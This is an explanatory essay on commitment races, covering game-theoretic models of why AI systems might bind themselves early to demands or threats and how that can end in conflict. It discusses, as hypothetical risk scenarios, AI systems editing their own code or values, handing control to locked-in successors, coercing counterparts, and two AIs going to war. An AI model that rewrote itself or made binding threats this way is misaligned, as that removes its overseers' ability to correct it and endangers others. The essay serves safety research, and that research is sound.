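# Early Binding Commitment in AI Systems and Commitment Races

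## The basic ideas of binding commitment and bargaining

A binding commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future choices and cannot later undo, or can undo only at a loss too large to be worthwhile. Binding commitments can let agents cooperate when they have no reason to trust each other, but they can also lead the same agents into a conflict that none of them wanted. Economists have studied both effects since the 1950s, in wage talks, tariff negotiations and nuclear strategy. Researchers have since begun to study binding commitments in AI systems, which may be able to bind themselves in ways that people and governments cannot.

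DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives a short example. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither system can verify the other's commitment until some time after it is made, so both may lock in 60% before they can check. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. If the conflict is harmful enough, each system would have done better to take the 40% that the other's demand left over.

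In what researchers call a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before the others do, so all of them commit sooner than is good for them together. Why would an agent bind itself before it knows much about its counterpart, the other agent in the bargain? Does building the ability to commit make matters worse, even when the builders want it for cooperation? What could slow the agents down? The ideas needed to answer these questions are mostly older than modern AI.

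### Chicken and the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, drive straight at each other. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game in the 1950s, as the historian Lawrence Freedman recounted in the New Statesman in 2017. The payoffs below are illustrative. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

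| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A's best move depends on how likely A thinks B is to swerve. If A assigns this a probability of p, A's expected payoff is p − 10(1 − p) from going straight and −(1 − p) from swerving. A should therefore go straight only if p is greater than 0.9. The same calculation applies to B.

Suppose that B throws the steering wheel out of the window in plain view. B can no longer swerve, so p drops to zero, and A swerves to lose 1 rather than 10. B is better off for having given up an option, even though nothing else has changed. The commitment works only if A sees it in time and can still swerve, so if both drivers throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

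The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled coming up with the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then spending five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where it kept coming up in practice.

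Schelling's main illustration is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe a claim that the buyer won't pay more. So the buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

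Schelling also noted that the seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A bet of this kind therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to negotiate.

### The demand game

Chicken offers each side two moves. When the sides can divide a resource, the simplest model is the demand game, which game theorists usually credit to the mathematician John Nash. Each of two sides claims a share of a pie without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the whole pie, each side gets what it claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

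Suppose A expects B to claim 60%. A's best claim is then 40%, since 41% would bring nothing and 39% would leave 1% unclaimed. The same reasoning holds for any pair of claims that exactly uses up the pie: neither side can gain by changing its own claim alone. Splits of 50/50, 60/40 and 99/1 are all stable in this sense, and the rules of the game do not determine which one occurs. Schelling saw the same indeterminacy in ordinary haggling, where at least one party would have been willing to accept less than it got in any given outcome, and the other party knows it. A visible commitment removes the indeterminacy. Once A can see that B is committed to 60%, A can have 40% or nothing.

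The "nothing" in the model stands for whatever happens when talks fail, and real conflict can leave both sides worse off than if they had never met. This can happen even if only one side is greedy. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one agent will demand 50% no matter what, and the other will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. These demands are incompatible even though the first looks fair.

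Schelling described a case close to the CLR example seventy years earlier. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. When a buyer and seller bargain face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter, the words bind on signature, but the other side sees them only on delivery. Both may then sign before either letter arrives, and there is no sale. The verification delay between two AI systems corresponds to the time a letter spends in the post. Schelling thought that knowing about this danger would make each side more reluctant to commit, so a delay does not necessarily mean that both will commit.

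### Kinds of commitment

A commitment can be binding without being credible, meaning that the other side has no good reason to believe the agent will carry it out. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out his steering wheel when it is too dark for the other driver to see has bound himself but gained nothing. If he throws out a convincing spare and keeps the real wheel, his commitment is credible but not binding. In Schelling's examples, the tactic depends on both making the commitment and communicating it persuasively.

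*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change an agent's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. The house buyer's bet is soft because the buyer could still pay $17,000 and lose the bet, while the missing steering wheel is hard because the driver can no longer swerve.

The most important distinction for AI is between unconditional and conditional commitments. An agent that makes an unconditional commitment narrows its own choices whatever others do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) formally describes this as a subset of the agent's possible actions, from which the agent promises to choose. A conditional commitment is a rule that determines the agent's action from the other agents' commitments. Deterrence requires a conditional commitment. A state that commits to fight whatever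 happens gives its neighbor no reason to hold back, so it has to commit to fight if attacked and keep the peace otherwise. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an example that Dafoe and colleagues cite, American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote on condition that enough other states make the same pledge.

Conditional commitments can do more than unconditional ones, but they are harder to make. Dafoe and colleagues attribute this to the more complex pattern of behavior to which the agent must bind itself. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that AI agents may also have to show each other their strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical.

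### How an AI system could bind itself

Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the methods he listed, such as staking one's reputation or stirring up public opinion, are uncertain. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that an advanced AI could commit itself much more easily, since it could "just alter the code". Researchers have described several ways an AI might make such commitments.

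- The system could edit its own code or values. DiGiovanni counts a change to an agent's values, or to its decision theory (the rules by which it gets from beliefs and goals to choices), as a commitment, and includes the resolve to follow an updateless policy, which an agent chooses from an earlier state of belief and keeps to whatever it learns later. A person who makes a promise usually still feels the temptation to break it, whereas an edited system might not.
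- It could build a successor with the demand already fixed in it and hand over control. A person who has promised something is still there to think again, while the system that built the successor may have no further say.
- It could send out subagents, subordinate AI systems that act on its behalf, under instructions that the counterpart can audit. Anyone who relies on a human promise has to judge the promiser's character, and here the counterpart could read the instructions instead. Schelling described the human forerunner, a bargaining agent whose orders are visible to the other side and difficult or impossible to change.
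- It could use an outside enforcer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts, which AI agents might reach through an interface to existing human institutions or through new ones built for them. Dafoe and colleagues add smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out. A broken human promise usually costs nothing until somebody decides to act on it, and software can impose the penalty automatically.

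It is less clear how well these methods would convince a counterpart. Kokotajlo expects that AI systems will also find it easier than people do to make their commitments credible. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives reasons for doubt: the counterpart may be unable to inspect all of the code, and the owner may change it after the inspection. An AI system might therefore bind itself easily but be slow to prove that it has done so, which is the combination that produces two demands of 60%.

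### Commitment as a cure for conflict

Many conflicts happen because somebody lacks the power to commit, although so far this section has presented that power as a way to gain an advantage over others. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with payoffs such as these.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
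| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Better information would not help, because both players already know everything in the table. But suppose, as Dafoe and colleagues do, that A can commit to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would not have helped A, because B would have defected and taken 5.

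Schelling noted that if both players must move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. AI systems can do this by letting each other read their programs before play begins. Each adopts the strategy that DiGiovanni describes, which is to cooperate if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy. Two systems with this program cooperate and get 3 each. If one system has a different program, the other defects and the first gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Conditional Recall* traces the idea of agents that commit to source code and inspect each other's programs to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work.

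War between states can have the same cause. Dafoe and colleagues cite political scientists, including James Fearon and Robert Powell, who argue that rational agents fail to cooperate only because they lack information or cannot make credible threats and promises. The second problem is especially serious when one side is growing stronger. Suppose two equally strong states share a territory worth 100, and a war today would leave each with 40 on average after its losses. One state is growing stronger fast and will soon be able to demand 80. It would settle now for 55 and leave its neighbor 45 permanently, since both would then do better than by fighting. But nothing will hold it to the deal once it is strong. The neighbor therefore expects to end up with 20 and prefers to fight today for 40. If the rising state could commit itself now to keeping the deal, neither state would have a reason to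 fight.

Schelling gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to release the prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise to say nothing, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. He also pointed out that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right benefits the corporation because nobody would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its debts.

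DiGiovanni doubts that the same kind of conditional commitment would be enough to fix the CLR example. Each system would demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible demand. But if a system is known to back down when demands clash, its counterpart has a reason to demand more. Each system can foresee this and may decide that it is safer to make its demand unconditional.

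## Why it can pay to commit first and to demand the most

An AI system has a reason to make its demand unconditional if it expects others to ask for more from anyone who backs down. *The Commitment Races problem* extends this reasoning to a class of agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. He uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean agents that choose their actions entirely by their expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. For example, a shopkeeper who pays protection money because a fire would cost more may well be a consequentialist in this sense, but one who refuses because the gang has no right to the money is not.

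### Why consequentialists race to commit

A consequentialist gives in to a credible threat if giving in would harm it less, now and later, than refusing. It doesn't matter to the agent that the other side created the danger on purpose. It will also make threats itself if it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. Kokotajlo therefore calls consequentialists both "cowards" and "bullies".

When two such agents meet, the outcome depends on whose commitment is already in place when the other decides. As in the demand game, the second agent can then only take what is left or fight. Self-defense is also a reason to commit early, because an agent that expects a threat can protect itself by committing to refuse before the threat arrives.

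The agents would all do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing a little before the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns with a growing pot of money. On each turn, a player can either pass or take the larger part of the pot and end the game. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to take the money one turn before the other does.

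*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI agent that loses money because it would predictably give in to a threat. The agent has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that considers only what its action will cause does pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not have released it if the agent were going to refuse.

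Blackmailers also gain if they can commit to stopping once the victim pays. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. The paper also warns that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if their owners can make credible threats that depend on complicated demands.

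### "First" means first in order of learning

Kokotajlo notes that "first" and "later" depend on which commitments an agent has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and makes choices along the way.

Suppose B commits to a demand on Monday, and A commits to one on Tuesday without knowing about B's. B gains nothing by committing first, because A doesn't adjust to B's demand. Now suppose A uses B's source code to work out on Monday what B will demand on Tuesday. If A adjusts its own demand to accommodate B's, B has in effect moved first, even though A acted earlier.

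*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two moves simultaneous if neither player knows the other's action when choosing, and sequential if one player can see the other's action and respond to it. Programs that read each other's code add another possibility, since each can try to make its action depend on the other's. If both do this by simulating each other, they run forever. Programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do can avoid this loop. For example, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate does cooperate with a copy of itself.

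Agents that can read each other in this way may not need to race. But such a loop can have more than one stable result, and the agents need some way to choose between them. In the demand game, for example, each agent prefers a different stable division.

### How learning can hurt

Learning something for free can hurt an agent in bargaining, because the counterpart may choose its own move according to how the agent will react. An agent that acts alone does not face this risk, because it can always ignore what it learned.

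In Chicken, A might plan to watch B and go straight only if B swerves. A never crashes under this plan, but if B finds out about it, B will go straight and A will swerve. Because A's move depends on B's, B controls what A does. If A had committed to going straight, and B had learned of this in time, B would have swerved.

A can learn about B without watching it, by running a rough simulation of B or just thinking about B's incentives. Suppose A starts with a vague opinion that B is probably cautious. After a few minutes' thought, A might realize that B has good reasons to commit to going straight and has probably done so. A would then swerve, and B can rely on this if it can predict A's reasoning. A may see this danger, stop thinking and commit to going straight based on its first vague opinion. If B does the same, they crash, both having acted on much less information than they could have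 had. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to be greatest when other agents can observe an agent's thoughts, because bluffing is then impossible.

A could keep thinking and disregard whatever it would rather not have learned, but it would have to resolve to do this beforehand, as an agent with an updateless policy does, and that is itself an early commitment. If A decides what to disregard after learning it, the decision depends on what A has learned, and B can take advantage of this too.

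Being better at prediction can therefore be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a demand game over 10 units between a human and an AI system that can predict what the human will do. The human knows this and claims 9. The system foresees the claim, so its best response is to claim 1.

An agent can defend itself by refusing to look at its counterpart's demand. If the counterpart knows that the agent will not see the demand, it cannot expect the agent to give way. *Do people make strategic commitments* reports an experiment in which one player made a demand and the other could commit in advance not to see it. Avoiding the information was the second player's best strategy, but players learned to do so only after substantial time. There was only weak evidence that the physical order of the moves mattered. An agent that cannot see a demand, however, also cannot adjust its own to avoid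 a conflict.

Moving first is an advantage only in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns the other's move before choosing wins every time. A seller who is unsure what a house is worth may prefer the buyer to name a price first. The pressure to commit arises in games like Chicken, where a player who sees that the other has committed does best to yield.

### A model of committing or waiting

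A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how often this pressure leads to conflict. Two agents, A and B, share 100 units. Each either commits to a demand of d units, where d is more than 50, or waits. Neither knows what the other has done until both have chosen. If only one commits, it gets d and the other gets the rest. If both wait, they split the units equally. If both commit, their demands add up to more than 100, so they conflict and each loses k units.

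| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 100 − d, d |
| A commits | d, 100 − d | −k, −k |

As in Chicken, there are two equilibria, each with one agent committing and the other waiting. Neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, because the one that commits gets d and would get only 50 by waiting, while the one that waits gets 100 − d and would lose k by committing. Both equilibria avoid conflict, but each agent prefers the one in which it commits. Nothing in the game determines which equilibrium they reach, and the agents can't agree on their roles because they choose without seeing each other's choice.

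There is also an equilibrium in which both agents behave alike and leave the choice to chance. Suppose B commits with probability p. A's expected payoff is then

- (1 − p)d − pk from committing, and
- 50(1 − p) + p(100 − d) from waiting.

A is willing to leave its choice to chance only if these are equal, which gives (1 − p)(d − 50) = p(100 − d + k). The left side is what A gains by committing when B waits, and the right side is what A loses by committing when B commits, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for p gives

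p = (d − 50) / (50 + k).

The same calculation applies to B, so the probability that both agents commit is p², and each gets 50 − p(d − 50) on average. The table gives some examples.

| Demand (d) | Conflict cost (k) | Chance that each commits | Chance of conflict | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 90 | 0 | 80% | 64% | 18 |
| 60 | 50 | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| 90 | 50 | 40% | 16% | 34 |
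| 90 | 150 | 20% | 4% | 42 |

Both agents would get 50 if they could agree to wait. If conflict brings no penalty beyond the lost units, being able to commit to 60 leaves each agent 2 units worse off on average, while being able to commit to 90 leaves each 32 units worse off. A larger penalty for conflict leaves the agents better off, because they commit less often.

That last result depends on each agent judging the other correctly. The formula also implies that A should commit if it thinks B's chance of committing is below (d − 50)/(50 + k), and wait if it thinks the chance is higher. With a demand (d) of 90 and a loss from conflict (k) of 50, this threshold is 40%. If each agent believes the other has a 30% chance of committing, both will commit, and conflict will follow every time. An agent that commits before learning about its counterpart is especially likely to make this kind of mistake.

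### Why the demand goes up

Now suppose each agent can also choose how much to demand when it commits. If the other agent waits, the committing agent gets whatever it demands. If the other agent has already committed to more than half, the committing agent loses k whether it demands 60 or 90. Raising the demand from 60 to 90 therefore gains 30 units if the other agent waits and loses nothing if it has committed. Raising it from 90 to 99 gains another 9 units, again with nothing to lose.

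An agent that has already decided to commit blindly to more than half therefore has no reason to moderate its demand. But when both agents reason this way, both do very badly. With a demand of 99 and no conflict cost, each agent commits with 98% probability, they conflict 96% of the time, and each gets about 2 units on average. Raising the conflict cost to 50 lowers the chance of conflict to 24% and increases each agent's average to about 26 units.

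The demand rises this far only because the model makes three generous assumptions. First, a waiting agent accepts whatever is left, even a single unit. If it could get 30 by fighting, it would refuse anything less, and a demand above 70 would fail. Second, the loss from conflict is the same however large the demands were, whereas a counterpart might fight harder against a demand for 99 than against one for 60. Third, both agents can commit with certainty and without giving anything up. Economists have published models in which commitments can fail or require a sacrifice.

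### Reputation and retaliation

The most obvious objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that giving in can invite more demands. A child who hands over lunch money today may have to hand it over every day, so even a consequentialist has a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo accepts this for most ordinary situations, where reputation matters more than the immediate stakes, but his argument is about cases where the stakes are very high or reputation matters little.

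He adds that going first can remain an advantage even when agents deal with each other repeatedly, and cites the folk theorem. This result in game theory shows that when patient players meet repeatedly, almost any division can be stable as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone, because the players can punish anyone who departs from it. An agent could therefore commit early to punishing every departure from a division that favors it. However, the theorem shows only that such a lopsided division can last, not that the first agent to commit will get one.

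Reputation and retaliation can also discourage an agent from committing. In the model, an agent that commits against a waiting agent gets d instead of 50, so it gains nothing if it later loses d − 50 or more because others stop dealing with it or strike back. A later loss of 10 cancels the gain from demanding 60, but an agent that demanded 90 would still gain 30. A fixed penalty therefore discourages small demands more than large ones. To discourage both, the penalty has to grow with the demand.

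Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might make serious threats or fight costly battles even though people seldom do. He suggests that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. They may also care less about reputation, partly because their threats could be more devastating, and partly because they may not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit a show of weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly battles, especially where there is no government to stop them, and that AI systems should do better than that. These are reasonable guesses, but he offers no evidence that AI systems will turn out this way.

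### Counterparts that do not yield

The argument also assumes that the counterpart will give in. Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend said, in effect, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move." Kokotajlo did not comply. If others know in advance that an agent always refuses such threats, they have no reason to make them.

It doesn't have to refuse every time. Suppose that a waiting agent in the model accepts an unequal demand with probability q and otherwise fights. An agent that commits to d against it then expects qd − (1 − q)k. This is less than the 50 it would get by waiting if

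q < (50 + k) / (d + k).

If conflict carries no extra penalty, the waiting agent can make demands of 60 and 90 unprofitable by accepting them just under five times in six and five times in nine, respectively. If the penalty is 50, it can accept them about 90% and 71% of the time with the same result. An agent facing this policy gains nothing by demanding more.

The policy is hard for a consequentialist to follow. Once the demand has been made, accepting it is always better than fighting, so the agent has to bind itself in advance or care about something other than consequences. The policy is therefore one more early commitment. It also deters only agents that think about how their counterparts will respond. If the other side locked in a demand of 90 without considering this, refusing it leads to conflict without having deterred the demand.

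Under Kokotajlo's definition, an agent that refuses threats on principle is not a consequentialist. How far his argument applies to real AI systems depends on how closely they resemble the agents he describes and how many of the agents they meet do too.

### The wish to think longer

An advanced AI might make a foolish commitment even if people can already see where the race leads. Kokotajlo thinks agents will want to learn and think more before doing anything drastic. But they will also want to influence others who may be learning about them, and he expects this to make them commit much sooner than they otherwise would. When they commit, they might therefore know less than people do now, at least in some of the ways that matter. Even a system wiser than its makers could make mistakes that nobody has foreseen.

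Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He also once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't commit himself.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes this time pressure, mainly because an agent can keep thinking until it reads the others' commitments. How much time that leaves depends on what counts as reading them. If an agent can guess a commitment just by thinking about its counterpart's incentives, it may have very little time.

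Another objection is that an agent that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments of the same form, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but would not count on it. An agent could well be competent in most things and still make one bad commitment early on.

### Two definitions of bullying

Early commitments can end in disaster even when the agents are not greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One system defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, all-out war follows.

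Both solutions are well-known definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, and wastes nothing that either side could use. The two solutions often give the same division, but not always.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product, which is 50 each (50 × 50 = 2,500, while 60 × 40 = 2,400). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A the same fraction of 100 as it gives B of 50. That fraction is two thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33.

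If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A asks for 67 and B asks for 50, which adds up to 117. B thinks A is asking for 17 units too many, A thinks the same of B, and each has bound itself to punish the other. If they had adopted each other's definitions, A would have asked for 50 and B for 33, leaving 17 units over. Whether the two systems go to war therefore depends on which definition each chose years earlier, before either knew the other existed.

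Kokotajlo claims that the stakes are high enough that preventing disasters like this deserves much more thought than it had received by 2019. He does not say that such disasters are the default outcome.

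## What bargaining models and laboratory experiments show about early commitment

Kokotajlo argues that commitment races could end in disaster, but does not estimate how often they would. Economists have modeled how often commitment leads to conflict in simple bargains, and some have tested their models' predictions in laboratory experiments. The results range from almost certain conflict to immediate agreement, and depend largely on how reliable the commitments are and whether anyone can back down.

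### Commitments that may fail

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, formalized Schelling's argument. In the model, two bargainers each try to commit to a demand, and each has private information about the penalty it would face for backing down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarizes Crawford's finding that disagreement can occur and that, if large penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of it. Conflict is hardest to rule out when commitments seldom hold because a bargainer who expects the other side to be free to back down has little to lose by making an aggressive demand, and both bargainers are in this position.

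Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied a simpler version. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to attempt a commitment, which succeeds with probability q. They assumed that players rule out any strategy that does worse than another no matter what the opponent does, then repeat this with the remaining strategies. If q is below 1, the only outcome left is that both players try to commit to the whole pie, and they end up in conflict with probability q².

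The reasoning is easiest to follow in the earlier commit-or-wait model, where agents have 100 units to share and lose only those units if they conflict. An agent that stays flexible, or tries to commit and fails, behaves like the waiting agent in that model.

An agent gains nothing by trying to commit to 50 or less, because a flexible agent already gets 50 from a flexible counterpart and can always take what a committed counterpart leaves over. Each agent can therefore expect any attempt by the other to be for more than 50. As before, an agent that demands more than half has no reason to moderate its demand, so each will either try to take all 100 or stay flexible.

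If B stays flexible, A gains by trying. If B tries to take everything, A's expected payoff is

- 50(1 − q) from staying flexible, because A gets 50 if B's attempt fails and nothing if it succeeds, and
- 100q(1 − q) + 50(1 − q)² from trying, which simplifies to 50(1 − q²).

The second amount is larger by 50q(1 − q). As long as an attempt costs less than that, A and B should each try to commit, regardless of what the other does.

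| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Conflict | One agent takes everything | Equal split | Average payoff to each | Payoff to A if only B tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 9.5 | 5 |

The payoffs leave out the small cost of trying to commit. Both agents would get 50 if neither tried, so the game has turned from Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

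The case q = 1 is different because attempts to commit never fail. If the counterpart is also trying to commit, A's attempt can help only if the counterpart's fails, so at q = 1 A would pay the cost for nothing and does better to stay flexible. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three surviving outcomes in this case. In two of them, one player takes everything without conflict. In the third, conflict is very likely, as in the commit-or-wait model with a demand of 99. The two peaceful outcomes disappear when commitments are slightly unreliable.

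The result also assumes that agents who clash lose only their share. Suppose each loses a further k units. Against a counterpart that tries to take everything, trying to do the same is then worthwhile only if 50(1 − q) is greater than qk, even if the attempt itself uses no resources. So k must be below 50 if q is 0.5, and below about 5.6 if q is 0.9. With a larger k, the agents are playing Chicken again. The q² result therefore doesn't cover highly reliable commitments combined with very destructive conflict, as in Kokotajlo's war between two AI systems. Such agents may still clash, but they also have other reasonable options.

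### Choosing when to commit

In a game that Hamilton and Slutsky introduced in 1990, players also choose when to act. Two firms sell the same product, and each sets its output in one of two periods. A firm that waits can see whether the other has already committed, and to what output. Since the price falls as total output rises, a firm that visibly commits to a large output gives the other a reason to produce less. Economists call the result a Stackelberg outcome, after the economist who analyzed leading and following firms in 1934.

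Hamilton and Slutsky concluded that one firm would lead and the other would follow, but could not tell which would lead. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, argued that the firm with lower costs would lead, because committing is less risky for it. In an example that fits their model, the price is 24 minus total output, and each unit costs the high-cost firm 8 to make and the low-cost firm 4. The high-cost firm's profit comes first in each cell.

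| | Low-cost firm waits | Low-cost firm commits |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost firm waits | 16, 64 | 4, 72 |
| High-cost firm commits | 18, 49 | −12, 24 |

The high-cost firm gains 2 by committing if the other firm waits and loses 16 if the other firm also commits, so it should commit only if it thinks the chance of the other committing is below 11%. The low-cost firm gains 8 or loses 25 in the same cases, so it can accept a chance of up to 24%.

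Van Damme and Hurkens compared the two Stackelberg outcomes by risk dominance, a criterion for choosing the safer equilibrium when neither player knows which one the other has in mind. When each player has two options, the safer equilibrium is the one with the larger product of each player's loss from deviating alone. This product is 16 × 8 = 128 if the low-cost firm leads and 2 × 25 = 50 if the high-cost firm does, so the low-cost firm leads in the safer equilibrium. They proved that this also holds when the firms can choose any output.

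This result is more hopeful than a clash, but it requires each firm to know the other's costs and to reason about risk in the same way. If the firms' costs are equal, so are the two products, and the criterion gives no answer. Two similar AI systems with similar stakes would have this problem.

In this model, uncertainty about the other firm's commitment gives a firm more reason to wait. If the other firm's average output stays the same, a firm that commits early earns the same average profit however unpredictable that output is, while a firm that waits can adjust to the output it sees. This ordinary benefit of information weighs against Kokotajlo's argument that learning about a counterpart can hurt. Van Damme and Hurkens also review models in which a firm that knows more about demand, or is less averse to risk, may become the leader.

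Early commitment can also lead to a worse outcome for players who want the same thing. In *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) describe a game in which two players each get 2 if both choose one action, 1 if both choose another, and nothing if their choices differ. If each expects poor coordination later and expects the other to commit now to the worse action, both have a reason to commit to it. They then get 1 each, although neither would have lost anything by waiting if they could have counted on coordinating later.

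### Committing before the size of the surplus is known

Agents that commit early may also be unsure how much there is to divide. In *Preemption or Wait and See?*, Güth and Ritzberger (1999) modeled two parties dividing a surplus of random size. Each party can commit to a demand before learning the size or wait until both can see it. If an early demand exceeds the surplus, the talks break down. Güth and Ritzberger concluded that when the uncertainty is small enough, committing early is still dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other party does. With greater uncertainty, the outcome depends on the probabilities of different sizes and on how much the parties dislike risk.

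For example, suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 90 to 110 units, and the other party will wait. A demand of 90 is certain to succeed and yields 90, while waiting for an equal split yields 50 on average. If the surplus could be anything from 0 to 200 with equal likelihood, the best demand is 100. That demand fails half the time, so it also yields 50 on average, and anyone who dislikes risk would rather wait.

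A later version, *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002), instead states that when uncertainty is small, there are two stable outcomes, and one party takes almost the whole surplus in each. This fits the logic of Chicken better. If B has already committed to 85 of a surplus between 90 and 110, A can wait and take the remaining 5 to 25 units. Committing to 5 would bring A only 5, and committing to more would risk a breakdown. A does better to wait, so committing is not the best response to every move B could make.

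The 2002 version also considers a weaker kind of commitment, in which a party can bind itself only to making the first offer. The division is then much more balanced. The kind of commitment an agent can make may therefore matter as much as how early it commits.

### Commitments that agents can soften

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment to 99 units is as likely to hold as a commitment to 60. In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the strength of a commitment depends on the demands. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player can stick to its own or accept what the other's demand leaves, but giving way carries a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. If neither gives way, they try again in the next round.

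Suppose B has demanded 50 of 100 units and loses one extra unit for each unit it concedes. If A demands 60, B can concede 10 units and end up with 40 − 10 = 30. If A demands 90, B would have to concede 40 and end up with 10 − 40 = −30. B may well accept the first demand, but would prefer no deal to the second. The larger demand therefore strengthens B's commitment as well as A's.

This gives both sides a reason for moderation. Dutta shows that players agree immediately if they would abandon any plan that both could improve on. As the penalties for conceding become very large, only one division remains possible, with shares that depend on each player's patience and penalty. Without the assumption about plans, players may start with extreme demands and soften them over time, but they eventually agree.

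In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav model commitments that gradually become harder to reverse. Players announce what they intend to do at a fixed deadline. They can change their plans at any time before then, but later changes reduce their payoffs more. Their example is a company deciding whether to enter a market where an established firm may fight it.

| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
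|---|---|---|
| Established firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Established firm doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Whichever firm could bind itself first would get its way. If that were the newcomer, it would enter, and the established firm would not fight. An established firm that moved first would commit to fighting, and the newcomer would stay out.

Now suppose that changing plans at time t costs t. A newcomer facing a fight would pay up to 10 to leave, so the established firm can still drive it out until time 10. Driving the newcomer out by fighting would raise the established firm's payoff from 5 to 10, before the cost of switching, so just before time 5 it would switch to fighting if the newcomer still planned to enter. The newcomer foresees this and stays out from the start. The established firm never has to announce a fight and gets 12, more than it could get by binding itself first.

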